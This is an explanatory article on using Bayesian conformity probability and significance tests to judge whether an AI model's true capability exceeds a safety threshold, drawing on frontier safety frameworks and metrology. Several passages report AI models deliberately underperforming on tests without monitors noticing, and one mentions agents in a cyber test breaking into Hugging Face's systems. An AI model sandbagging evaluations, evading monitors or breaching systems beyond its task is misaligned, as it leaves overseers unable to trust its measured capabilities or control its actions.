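# Bayesian conformity probability for AI capability thresholds: using priors to judge whether a model's true capability exceeds a limit

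## Capability thresholds, test scores and true capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI model takes on extra safety duties. Developers set these thresholds in published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

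Someone has to judge which side of the threshold a model is on, and much of the evidence is test scores, which contain error. Metrology, the science of measurement, has an established way to handle such error when testing things like voltmeters or waste water samples. The assessor combines the reading with what they already knew and calculates the probability that the true value lies within the limit, called the conformity probability. One minus this is the exceedance probability, the probability that the true value is over the limit. For AI models, the method is still largely a proposal.

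### A threshold in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

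A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The company committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and put every use of the model as an agent under monitoring. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation monitored and reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still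 on hold. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks that summer, but that pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it is not a clean measure of the threshold's effect on development. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

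If a dangerous model is wrongly judged to be below the threshold, it won't have the protections it needs. The opposite mistake holds up months of work unnecessarily.

### Why a score is not the capability

True capability, written Y from here on, is what the model can do under the conditions the threshold describes. An assessor cannot observe Y directly and instead observes a test score, written m, which can differ from Y for several reasons.

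A test score can differ from a model's true capability partly because tests are short. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing, OpenAI worried about contamination (the model might have seen the answers in training) and built a 20-item replacement from more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. With 20 items, one extra success or failure moves the score by five percentage points, and a different 20 would have given a somewhat different result. Scores can also vary between runs because language models normally produce their output by random sampling. The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

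The test itself may also measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing badly. Contamination raises scores, while weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts and tools, lowers them. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of safety policy changes that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though the company thought the risk of a large shortfall was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world. A model can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, reports that when testers pushed the model to do this, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the same concern.

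More tasks and repeated runs reduce the random scatter in test scores, but they don't correct errors caused by a leaked benchmark or a model that deliberately underperforms. The statistics of conformity assessment also handle random scatter much more easily than these errors.

### What the plain comparison throws away

In the running example, which is invented, a model scores 96 on an arbitrary scale where the threshold is 100. The obvious rule is to pass the model if its score is below the threshold, so this model passes. Metrologists call this rule simple acceptance.

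Simple acceptance gives the same verdict regardless of the size of the measurement error. Suppose the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation expressing doubt about the score, is 4 points. A score of 96 is then one standard uncertainty below the threshold of 100, and a model whose true capability exceeds the threshold could easily have produced it. If the standard uncertainty were 1 point, the same score would be four standard uncertainties below the threshold, and the model would pass comfortably.

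The rule also ignores everything the assessor knew before the test. The model might be a modest update of one that the same developer measured thoroughly, with experience suggesting a capability of about 90. Or it might have used far more training compute than its predecessor, with everyone expecting about 104. In the second case, a score of 96 would look surprisingly low and the pass would be less convincing, but the rule gives the same answer in both cases.

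One partial fix is a guard band, a margin between the threshold and the highest passing score. For example, an assessor might require a score below 93 instead of below 100. If the width of the margin is based on the test's uncertainty, the decision takes account of the size of the error, but still not of prior knowledge.

### How developers decide now

None of the major frameworks applies the plain comparison mechanically, although OpenAI's comes close at one step. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are levels of performance chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. If a model stays under them, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also order deeper investigation, such as work with outside experts, and its determination rests on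 what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". The company's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic relies on argument more than on fixed tests. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, the company states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument about safety, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the assessment is adequate. An earlier version of the policy included something like a guard band, a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how wide the buffer should be. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating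 AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses predefined capability levels. In its account of how it assesses risk, Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end with an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

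The main text of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's announcements about Astra, and Anthropic's policy do not give an exceedance probability, which is the probability that a model's capability is above a threshold. Anthropic describes its periodic Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but under its policy that risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, which is a different quantity.

Still, current threshold decisions already contain the elements of a probabilistic judgment, but without the numbers. "Cannot rule out" is a very loose statement about the probability that a model exceeds a threshold, since it fits a small probability as well as a large one. OpenAI also uses prior knowledge. It tests a new deployment only if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and it ordinarily asks for no further safety measures when a model is a compressed or fine-tuned version of one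 that it has already found to be below High. Reasoning from an earlier model to a later one in this way is probably sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI can see how much weight it carries.

By September, a conformity probability might not have added much in Astra's case. OpenAI reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. After a demonstration like that, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the wording of the threshold, such as how many systems count as "many". The probability would have been more useful on August 7, when the company had strong test results but no firm finding. It would also be useful whenever a developer wants to say that a model is *below* a threshold, because no single demonstration can establish that a model is unable to do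 something.

### Conformity assessment and JCGM 106

Conformity assessment determines whether a product, process, person or organisation meets a stated requirement. When the requirement is a numerical limit and the evidence is a measurement, the standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that metrologists cite as JCGM 106. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology wrote it, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it. Seven international bodies, covering fields from electrical engineering to clinical chemistry, created the committee in 1997 to maintain their joint guide to expressing measurement uncertainty and their joint vocabulary of measurement terms. JCGM 106 builds on both documents.

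An item conforms if its *true* value is within the limits, regardless of the reading. In a typical measurement, nobody can observe the true value directly. Someone measuring the length of a steel block, for example, sees only the indication of a micrometer closed on its ends. Every verdict on conformity is therefore an inference from the reading, and JCGM 106 treats conformity as "a matter of probability". Its term for the probability that an item meets the requirement is "conformance probability", which means the same as the conformity probability defined above.

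One of the committee's examples is a rule that industrial waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. Like a capability threshold, this is a single upper limit, so the vocabulary carries over fairly directly:

| Term in metrology | Waste water | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a sample of the water | a model, with the tools and access its users will have |
| Measurand (the quantity one intends to measure) | concentration of mercury | true capability, Y |
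| Tolerance limit | 10 nanograms per litre | threshold, T |
| Measured value | the laboratory's reading | score, m |
| Consumer | people downstream | the public |
| Producer | the factory | the developer |

The risks of the two possible mistakes are named after the consumer and producer in the last two rows. Consumer's risk is the probability of passing a model whose true capability is above the threshold, a mistake whose consequences fall on the public. Producer's risk is the probability of failing a model whose true capability is below it, which hurts the developer. For a given test, a stricter pass mark lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's. A more precise test can lower both, but costs more money. JCGM 106 provides methods for calculating the risks and leaves the choice of limits to business and policy.

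Two of the guide's conditions fit AI badly. It covers items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a written description that joins alternatives with "or", so someone has to choose a scale for expressing it as a number before any calculation can begin. The committee also assumes that the measurer has already corrected for every recognised significant systematic effect. Laboratories do this routinely when they test for mercury, but assessors of a language model would have to correct for contamination, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance, and they often can't say how large those effects are.

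### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior, one of the calculation's two inputs, is a probability distribution over the possible values of the model's true capability, based on what the assessor knows before using the test result. In the running example, the prior centres on 90 with a standard uncertainty of 4. Values near 90 are the most believable, 86 and 94 are quite possible, and 102 would be surprising.

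For each possible true capability, the likelihood gives the probability of the observed score. A model with a true capability of 95 would often score about 96 on this test, while a model at 108 would seldom score so low. The likelihood is easy to confuse with the probability of a true capability given the score. The safety question concerns that second probability, and calculating it from the likelihood requires a prior.

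The posterior is what the assessor should believe after combining the prior with the measurement. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the most weight to values that were plausible beforehand and also explain the score well. In the running example, the prior and the measurement are equally uncertain, so if both follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the posterior is centred halfway between 90 and 96, at 93. It is also narrower than either of them because it uses information from both.

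If the prior is centred on 104 instead of 90 and nothing else changes, the same score of 96 gives a posterior centred on 100, exactly at the threshold, so the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is 50%. A rule that passes a model only when this exceedance probability is at most 5% would fail it, although simple acceptance would pass it. With the original prior, the result depends on how much of the posterior, which is centred on 93, lies above 100.

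## Calculating the probability that a model exceeds the threshold

To calculate the probability that a model exceeds the threshold, an assessor first derives the posterior distribution and then finds the area under its curve above the threshold. The mathematics is standard in metrology and statistics. The AI model scores and priors below are invented, except where a source is named.

### Bayes' theorem for a continuous quantity

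True capability can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so the probability that it is exactly 93 is zero, and only ranges can have positive probability. The prior is therefore a density, a curve where the area under it over a range is the probability that Y lies in that range.

Write η for a possible value of Y, g_0(η) for the prior density, and h(m | η) for the density of the score m if the true capability is η. Bayes' theorem, in the form used in OIML's edition of JCGM 106, is then

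g(η | m) = C · g_0(η) · h(m | η)

The left side is the posterior density. At each point on the scale, the assessor multiplies the prior density by the likelihood of the observed score. The constant C rescales the result so that the total area under the curve is 1.

The conformity probability is the part of that area at or below the threshold:

P(Y ≤ T | m) = ∫ g(η | m) dη, with η running from −∞ to T

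The probability that a model exceeds the threshold is one minus the conformity probability, which is the probability that its true capability is within the limit. The model either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so the probability describes what the assessor knows about the model. Two assessors with different information can calculate different probabilities without either making a mistake.

Neither formula requires a bell curve, which is popular mainly because it gives an answer short enough to write on one line. One of the guide's examples concerns the wobble of ball bearings, which can't be negative, so its prior is a lopsided curve that starts at zero. In such cases, a computer can calculate the probability numerically.

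### The normal case

Suppose the prior is normal (bell-shaped) with mean y_0 and standard uncertainty u_0. Suppose also that scores scatter normally around the true capability with standard uncertainty u_m, which the assessor has already estimated from the test's design and repeated runs. Each curve is an exponential, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the posterior is proportional to the exponential of

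−½ [ (η − y_0)²/u_0² + (m − η)²/u_m² ]

Now define two weights, w_0 = 1/u_0² and w_m = 1/u_m². Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in η turns the bracket into

(w_0 + w_m)(η − y)² + terms without η

where

y = (w_0·y_0 + w_m·m) / (w_0 + w_m)

The terms without η are the same at every point on the scale, so the constant C absorbs them. What remains is another normal curve with mean y and standard uncertainty

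u = 1/√(w_0 + w_m) = u_0·u_m / √(u_0² + u_m²)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score, with more weight on whichever is more certain. Halving the uncertainty of one quadruples its weight relative to the other. The posterior uncertainty u doesn't depend on the score, which is a bit strange. The assessor ends up just as confident when the score is far from the prior mean as when it is close.

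The exceedance probability follows directly:

P(Y > T | m) = 1 − Φ((T − y)/u)

Here Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The fraction (T − y)/u is the distance from the best estimate to the threshold, measured in standard uncertainties. If the estimate is 1.64 standard uncertainties below the threshold, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is 5%. At 2.33 it is 1%, and at 3.09 it is 0.1%.

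The guide applies the formula to a Zener diode, an electronic component whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. A laboratory measures −5.47 volts with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts. The measurement is 1.40 standard uncertainties below the limit, so the diode conforms with a probability of 92%. It would still fail under the 5% rule of the running example, because there is an 8% chance that its true voltage exceeds the limit.

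### Why one score gives three answers

The table applies the formula to a score of 96 with u_m = 4 and a threshold of 100. Both priors have u_0 = 4. The last column shows the highest score at which the model would still pass the 5% rule.

| Prior | y | u | (T − y)/u | Exceedance probability | Verdict | Highest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 4 | 1.00 | 15.9% | Fail | 93.4 |
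| Mean 90 | 93 | 2.83 | 2.47 | 0.7% | Pass | 100.7 |
| Mean 102 | 99 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 36% | Fail | 88.7 |

The score alone can't show whether the model exceeds the threshold, because different true capabilities can explain it equally well. A score of 96 is equally likely from a model with a true capability of 92 or 100, since both are 4 points away. Under the prior centred on 90, a true capability of 92 is about 20 times as plausible as one of 100, so the assessor should suspect that the score is higher than the model's true capability. Under the prior centred on 102, those odds are exactly reversed, and the assessor should suspect that the score is too low.

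The last column may be harder to accept, because with a prior mean of 90, a model could score 100.5, above the threshold, and still pass. This is correct if the prior is right, since most models that score 100.5 when an assessor has good reason to expect about 90 did so by luck. But the safety of the decision then depends on the prior mean as much as on the test.

### Vague and very precise priors

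When u_0 is much larger than u_m, the prior has little effect on the exceedance probability. Its weight approaches zero, y approaches the score and u approaches u_m. With the prior mean still at 90, raising u_0 from 4 to 40 gives an exceedance probability of 15.4%, close to the 15.9% in the "None" row. Having no prior is the limiting case of having an extremely vague one. Metrologists usually leave out the prior and rely on the measurement alone, because they typically know little about an item beforehand and have an accurate instrument.

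The opposite limit, where u_0 is tiny compared with u_m, is also useful. In a calibration, a laboratory measures a reference standard whose value it already knows very precisely, so y stays close to y_0 whatever the reading. If the reading differs from that value, the laboratory concludes that the instrument is off and keeps its belief about the standard.

This limiting case is dangerous for an AI model because the test has almost no influence on the result. With the earlier prior mean of 90 and u_0 set to 1, the assessor claims to know the model's capability to within a point before testing it. The score then has only a seventeenth of the total weight, and the model passes with any score up to about 233. Nobody would still believe the prior after seeing a score that high, but the formula has no check for the conflict.

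### Pass/fail tasks

Many tests for dangerous capabilities record whether each of a model's attempts at a task succeeds or fails, rather than a score on a continuous scale. True capability is then the model's underlying success rate, and the threshold is also a success rate. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the model fails all 50 attempts.

When a model fails all 50 attempts, its estimated success rate is 0%, and the usual formula for the standard uncertainty, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives zero. Taken literally, this result would mean that 50 failures prove the model can never succeed, so the formula is useless here.

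Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) worked out the JCGM 106 method for this kind of data. They write about factory inspection, where inspectors check a sample of items to judge whether a production process conforms, meaning that its share of defective items is no higher than some limit. The same formulas apply to AI models if we count successful attempts instead of defective items.

The prior is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1), where p is the success rate and the assessor picks a and b. The likelihood of k successes in n attempts is proportional to p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The parameters a and b therefore behave much like successes and failures the assessor has already seen.

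With a = 1 and no successes, the area above the threshold has a simple form:

P(p > T | 0 successes in n) = (1 − T)^(n + b)

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the exceedance probability for a Beta(1,b) prior with b = 1. This prior is flat, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 50 straight failures, the exceedance probability is 0.95^51, or 7.3%, and the model does not pass the 5% rule. With a Beta(1,19) prior, the probability after the same 50 failures is 0.95^69, or 2.9%, and the model passes. The model needs 58 straight failures to pass under the flat prior and 40 under Beta(1,19).

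Beta(1,19) is not an especially optimistic prior. Its mean success rate is 5%, right at the threshold, and it gives the model a 38% chance of exceeding the threshold before any test. The flat prior is much more pessimistic than it sounds, with a mean success rate of 50% and a 95% chance that the model exceeds the threshold. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, describe a "sceptical" prior for hardware tests, which gives the product only a small chance, such as 5%, of meeting its target. The flat prior fits that description because it gives the model only a 5% chance of being below the threshold. Statisticians have other candidates for a neutral prior, and these don't all lead to the same verdict.

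Evaluators of language models already use Beta posteriors, though not usually to judge a safety threshold. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own posterior, because an average over prompts can hide large differences between them. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, it found that one model was the reliable winner (preferred more than 75% of the time) on 23 of 80 prompts and its rival on about 20 others. A single run preferred the first model on 41 of the 80 prompts, which made the two look evenly matched. Similarly, 50 attempts spread over different tasks could have a low overall success rate even if the model nearly always manages one dangerous task.

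### Rare successes

A threshold of 5% is lenient. If a single success could be catastrophic, the rate that matters might be far lower, and a test with no successes would then be weak evidence that the model is below it. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why. For two competing hypotheses, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

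*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose a model produces harm on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and 520 prompts produce none. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the odds of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter. If the candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without harm would cut the odds tenfold. For rare harms, then, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the verdict depends mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

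Adding more prompts helps, but slowly. Kaur's better suggestion is to use a test that separates the hypotheses more sharply. In one illustration, a team of skilled attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unacceptably risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign would then divide the odds of unacceptable risk by nine. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates, so attackers who succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model provide no evidence about whether a model is acceptable.

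### The alternative: a significance test

An assessor can analyse the 50 failures without a prior. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided significance test. The assessor first assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold. If the observed result would be rare enough under that assumption, the assessor concludes that the rate is below the threshold.

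The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as low as the observed one if the true success rate were exactly at the threshold. For zero successes in n attempts, *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact formula, (1 − T)^n, where T is the threshold. With a 5% threshold and 50 attempts, the p-value is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. This is above the customary 5% significance level, so the assessor can't conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. Doing so would take at least 59 attempts with no successes.

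Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate a test's power, the chance that it clears a model whose true capability is below the threshold, which is often low. A model with a true success rate of 1%, a fifth of the threshold, has only a 55% chance of failing 59 attempts in a row. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They also propose a sequential test, which lets the assessor stop once the evidence is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

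This result is useful and doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The 7.7% is the probability of 50 failures *given* a success rate of 5%. Reading it as the probability that the model has the capability confuses the likelihood with the posterior. The American Statistical Association warned against this mistake in 2016 in *The ASA Statement on p values*.

The p-value can differ widely from the probability that the model has the capability. In a simplified case, the model either succeeds just over 5% of the time or can't do the task at all. Fifty failures have a probability of about 7.7% if the model has the capability and 100% if it doesn't. The p-value is 7.7% whatever the assessor believed before the test, but the probability that the model has the capability depends on that starting belief. If the assessor started at 50%, the probability is now 7.1%, which happens to be close to the p-value.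 If the assessor started at 90% because the model is a much larger successor to one that had the capability, it is 41%. If the assessor started at 1% because the model is small and old, it is 0.08%.

### When the two numbers nearly agree

Still, 7.7% and the flat-prior answer of 7.3% are suspiciously close. The table shows that this isn't a quirk of zero successes.

| Result in 50 attempts | p-value | Exceedance probability, Beta(1,1) | Exceedance probability, Beta(1,19) |
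|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes | 7.7% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 success | 27.9% | 26.9% | 13.4% |

For zero successes, the explanation is arithmetic, since the flat prior works like one additional failed attempt and turns 0.95^50 into 0.95^51. Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014), in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, found the same pattern when deciding whether a deer population was free of disease after every sampled animal had tested negative. The prior that reproduces the significance test exactly is a limiting case, Beta(1,0), which puts all its weight on every animal being infected. They called it "curiously pessimistic". *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reaches an equivalent result for groups of borrowers with few or no defaults, and calls the matching prior "conservative".

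On the smooth scale of the running example, the p-value exactly equals the exceedance probability with no prior. For a score of 96, the p-value is the probability that a model at exactly 100 would score 96 or lower, which is 15.9%. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) proves a more general result about "impartial" priors, which have a single peak at the threshold and fall away equally on both sides. If the measurement error is normal and the score is below the threshold, no such prior gives an exceedance probability lower than the p-value. For instance, a prior centred on 100 with u_0 = 4 gives 24%. As that prior gets vaguer, the probability falls towards 15.9% but never goes below it.

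Anyone who reads the p-value as an exceedance probability is therefore implicitly using the most favourable of the impartial priors. The actual probability is much higher than the p-value if the evidence from earlier models suggests a value of 102, and much lower if it suggests 90.

Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, also establish the equivalence for one-sided tests and use it to defend p-values against their critics. That defence fails when the prior puts a lump of probability on a single value. Casella and Berger give an example in which the p-value is 5% but the posterior probability of the hypothesis under test can't be lower than 21%, because half the prior sits on the boundary value. A lump elsewhere can instead make the posterior probability much lower than the p-value. For example, an assessor might reasonably believe that the model may be completely unable to do the task. If the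 assessor puts a 50% probability on a success rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates, the exceedance probability after 50 failures is 0.14%, about a fiftieth of the p-value.

### What each method guarantees

If a model's true success rate is at or above 5%, a significance test at the 5% level will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But the test doesn't limit the share of cleared models that are dangerous. If nearly every model an agency tests is dangerous, a large share of those that pass will be dangerous too.

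The exceedance probability is the probability that the particular model being assessed is over the threshold. If the prior accurately describes models of this kind, about 3% of those with an exceedance probability of 3% are over the threshold, but the share may differ if the prior is wrong. For example, an assessor using the Beta(1,19) prior passes a model after 40 consecutive failures, and a model with a success rate just over 5% has a 12.9% chance of failing that many times in a row. The flat prior requires 58 consecutive failures, which reduces that model's chance of passing to 5.1%.

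Heisey and colleagues used this kind of check to choose their prior. They wanted a Bayesian answer whose stated error rate would also hold across many surveys. The flat prior did well, but with the Jeffreys prior, another popular choice, the 95% upper bound on the infection rate in one of their examples was at or above the true rate only 87% of the time. They considered setting the bound too low unacceptable for disease surveillance, and the same argument seems to apply to dangerous capabilities.

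Göb and colleagues regard the two kinds of risk as complementary. Before a test, the result is unknown, so it makes sense to choose the number of attempts by asking how often a model with some worrying success rate would go undetected. Once the result is known, the true rate is still uncertain, so the posterior is the more useful guide to a decision. Wilson and Farrow similarly use one prior to plan the test and another, possibly more sceptical, to judge the result. This arrangement looks sensible for AI thresholds. A developer could fix the number of attempts with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's methods and then report both the p-value and the exceedance probability, since the second needs no further testing.

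But both numbers depend on the 50 attempts being independent. A model that recognised the test and decided to fail on purpose would fail all 50 because of that one decision. Both 0.95^50 and 0.95^51 would then be far too small, and no choice of a and b in the prior for the success rate would correct them. Kaur makes a related point that if a model adopts a single strategy after inferring that it is being tested, more tests can't yield more information than that strategy reveals.

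## What a test score says about true capability

The test result enters the calculation only through the likelihood, the probability of the observed score at each possible true capability. In the running example, with a score of 96 and u_m = 4, the likelihood curve peaks at a true capability of 96. It falls to 61% of its peak height at 92 and 100, and to 1% at 108. Because u_m sets the width of the curve, the calculation depends heavily on how the value of 4 was obtained.

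### Run error and task-sampling error

Part of u_m is run error, the scatter between repeated runs of the same tasks. The rest is task-sampling error, which comes from using these particular tasks rather than others.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the test has 16 tasks, and that the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half. If we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the result on a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from which task it is and 0.09 from the luck of the run. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

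0.16/n + 0.09/(nK)

Only the second term contains K, so extra runs can't shrink the first. The table converts this to the scale of the running example. The last column assumes the score stays at 96 and the assessor uses no prior.

| Test | Run error | Task-sampling error | u_m | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks, 1 run each | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 15.9% |
| 16 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 11.2% |
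| 16 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10.6% |
| 64 tasks, 1 run each | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

The model still fails the 5% rule after 1,600 attempts at the original tasks, but it passes after one attempt at each of 64 different tasks. Unfortunately, writing good new tasks usually costs much more than running more attempts.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the tasks are a random sample of those the threshold describes. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), which argues that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, points out that each question usually comes in a single hand-written phrasing, and language models can be sensitive to small changes in phrasing. Running the same phrasing a hundred times repeats any effect it has on the model's answers.

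### A single run compared with many

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* shows how large run error can be in practice by comparing one run of each benchmark with a posterior built from repeated runs. On 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step web research, the model answered 17 correctly (63%) in the single run. The posterior for its average success rate was centred on 54%, and the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was only 6.

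The 17 and the 6 aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time will probably count as a success in a single run, but it falls far short of 90%. Comparing 63% with 54% is fairer. That gap may not be due to luck alone, because the single run used greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word, while the repeated runs used random sampling. On three of the four benchmarks, the single run's average was above the posterior's 95% interval.

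Single runs also did not reliably show which tasks were hard. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model failed 4 of 15 tasks in its single run, but it solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts. For the hardest task, the posterior gave a 90% probability that the success rate was at least 3%. Even a low success rate matters for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can retry a task may need only one success.

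The same study used the posterior to choose which task to run next, favouring those where another result would reduce the uncertainty most. On the two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs on average than cycling through the tasks in order.

These posteriors all treat the tasks as fixed, so they account only for run error. If GAIA's 27 questions are taken as a sample of web research tasks in general, the task-sampling error could be nearly 10 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the single run's score and the posterior.

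### Item response theory

An average success rate counts every task equally. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each task a difficulty b and each model an ability η on the same scale. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η − b)/s))

This is a logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and s controls how quickly its chances improve on easier tasks. If s is 8 points, a model succeeds 73% of the time on a task 8 points below its ability and 95% of the time on one 24 points below.

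The assessor first estimates the tasks' difficulties from the results of many models. For each ability a new model might have, the assessor then calculates the probability of each of the model's observed successes and failures and multiplies these probabilities. The product is the likelihood of that ability. If all 16 tasks in the running example have a difficulty of 96 and the model solves 8 of them, the likelihood peaks at an ability of 96.

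Its width depends on how informative the tasks are. Each task contributes p(1 − p)/s² of information, where p is the model's chance of success. The standard uncertainty is one over the square root of the total. Sixteen tasks with p = 50% contribute 16 × 0.25/64 = 1/16, so u_m = 4. Easier tasks with p = 95% would each contribute less than a fifth as much.

The method can compare models that took different tests if enough tasks or models overlap to link the two scales. It also changes what capability means. Jo and Wilson note that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates in versions of the theory where some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

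The simple version assumes that every result is independent once ability and difficulty are known. Repeated runs of the same task violate this assumption, because a model that is unusually good at a task is good at it in every run. An assessor who ran the 16 tasks ten times and entered the results as 160 separate tasks would get u_m = 1.3 instead of the correct 3.3 from the table above.

### When the model passes everything

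A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. Suppose the 16 tasks have a difficulty of 60 instead of 96, and the model solves every one. The probability of that result is 28% at a true capability of 80, 69% at 90, 90% at 100 and 97% at 110, and it keeps rising towards 100% as capability increases. The result is therefore good evidence that the model is not very weak, but it gives no upper bound on the model's capability.

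Without a prior, the calculation breaks down completely. The area under the likelihood curve is infinite, so no constant C can rescale it to 1. With a prior, the calculation works, but the answer is mostly the prior:

| Prior (u_0 = 4) | Exceedance probability before the test | After 16 successes in 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 90 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Mean 102 | 69% | 71% |

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated this situation with past models. It kept only the tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, then tried to predict the abilities of the next half-year's models on harder tasks. Because scores on the easy tasks didn't distinguish the models, the baseline prediction for every new model was the average ability of the earlier ones.

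The study then looked for evidence in how the models solved the easy tasks. When a language model compared pairs of transcripts (the full records of the models' work), the squared prediction error fell to about a fifth of the baseline's. A saturated test may therefore still contain useful information if the assessor keeps the transcripts as well as the score. But judges that relied on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025, so the method failed on a new kind of model, when an assessor would most want help.

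### The Mythos Preview research tasks

Saturation has already affected a threshold decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assessed whether the model could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic had previously used a suite of automated research tasks to rule this out, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to cross the threshold.

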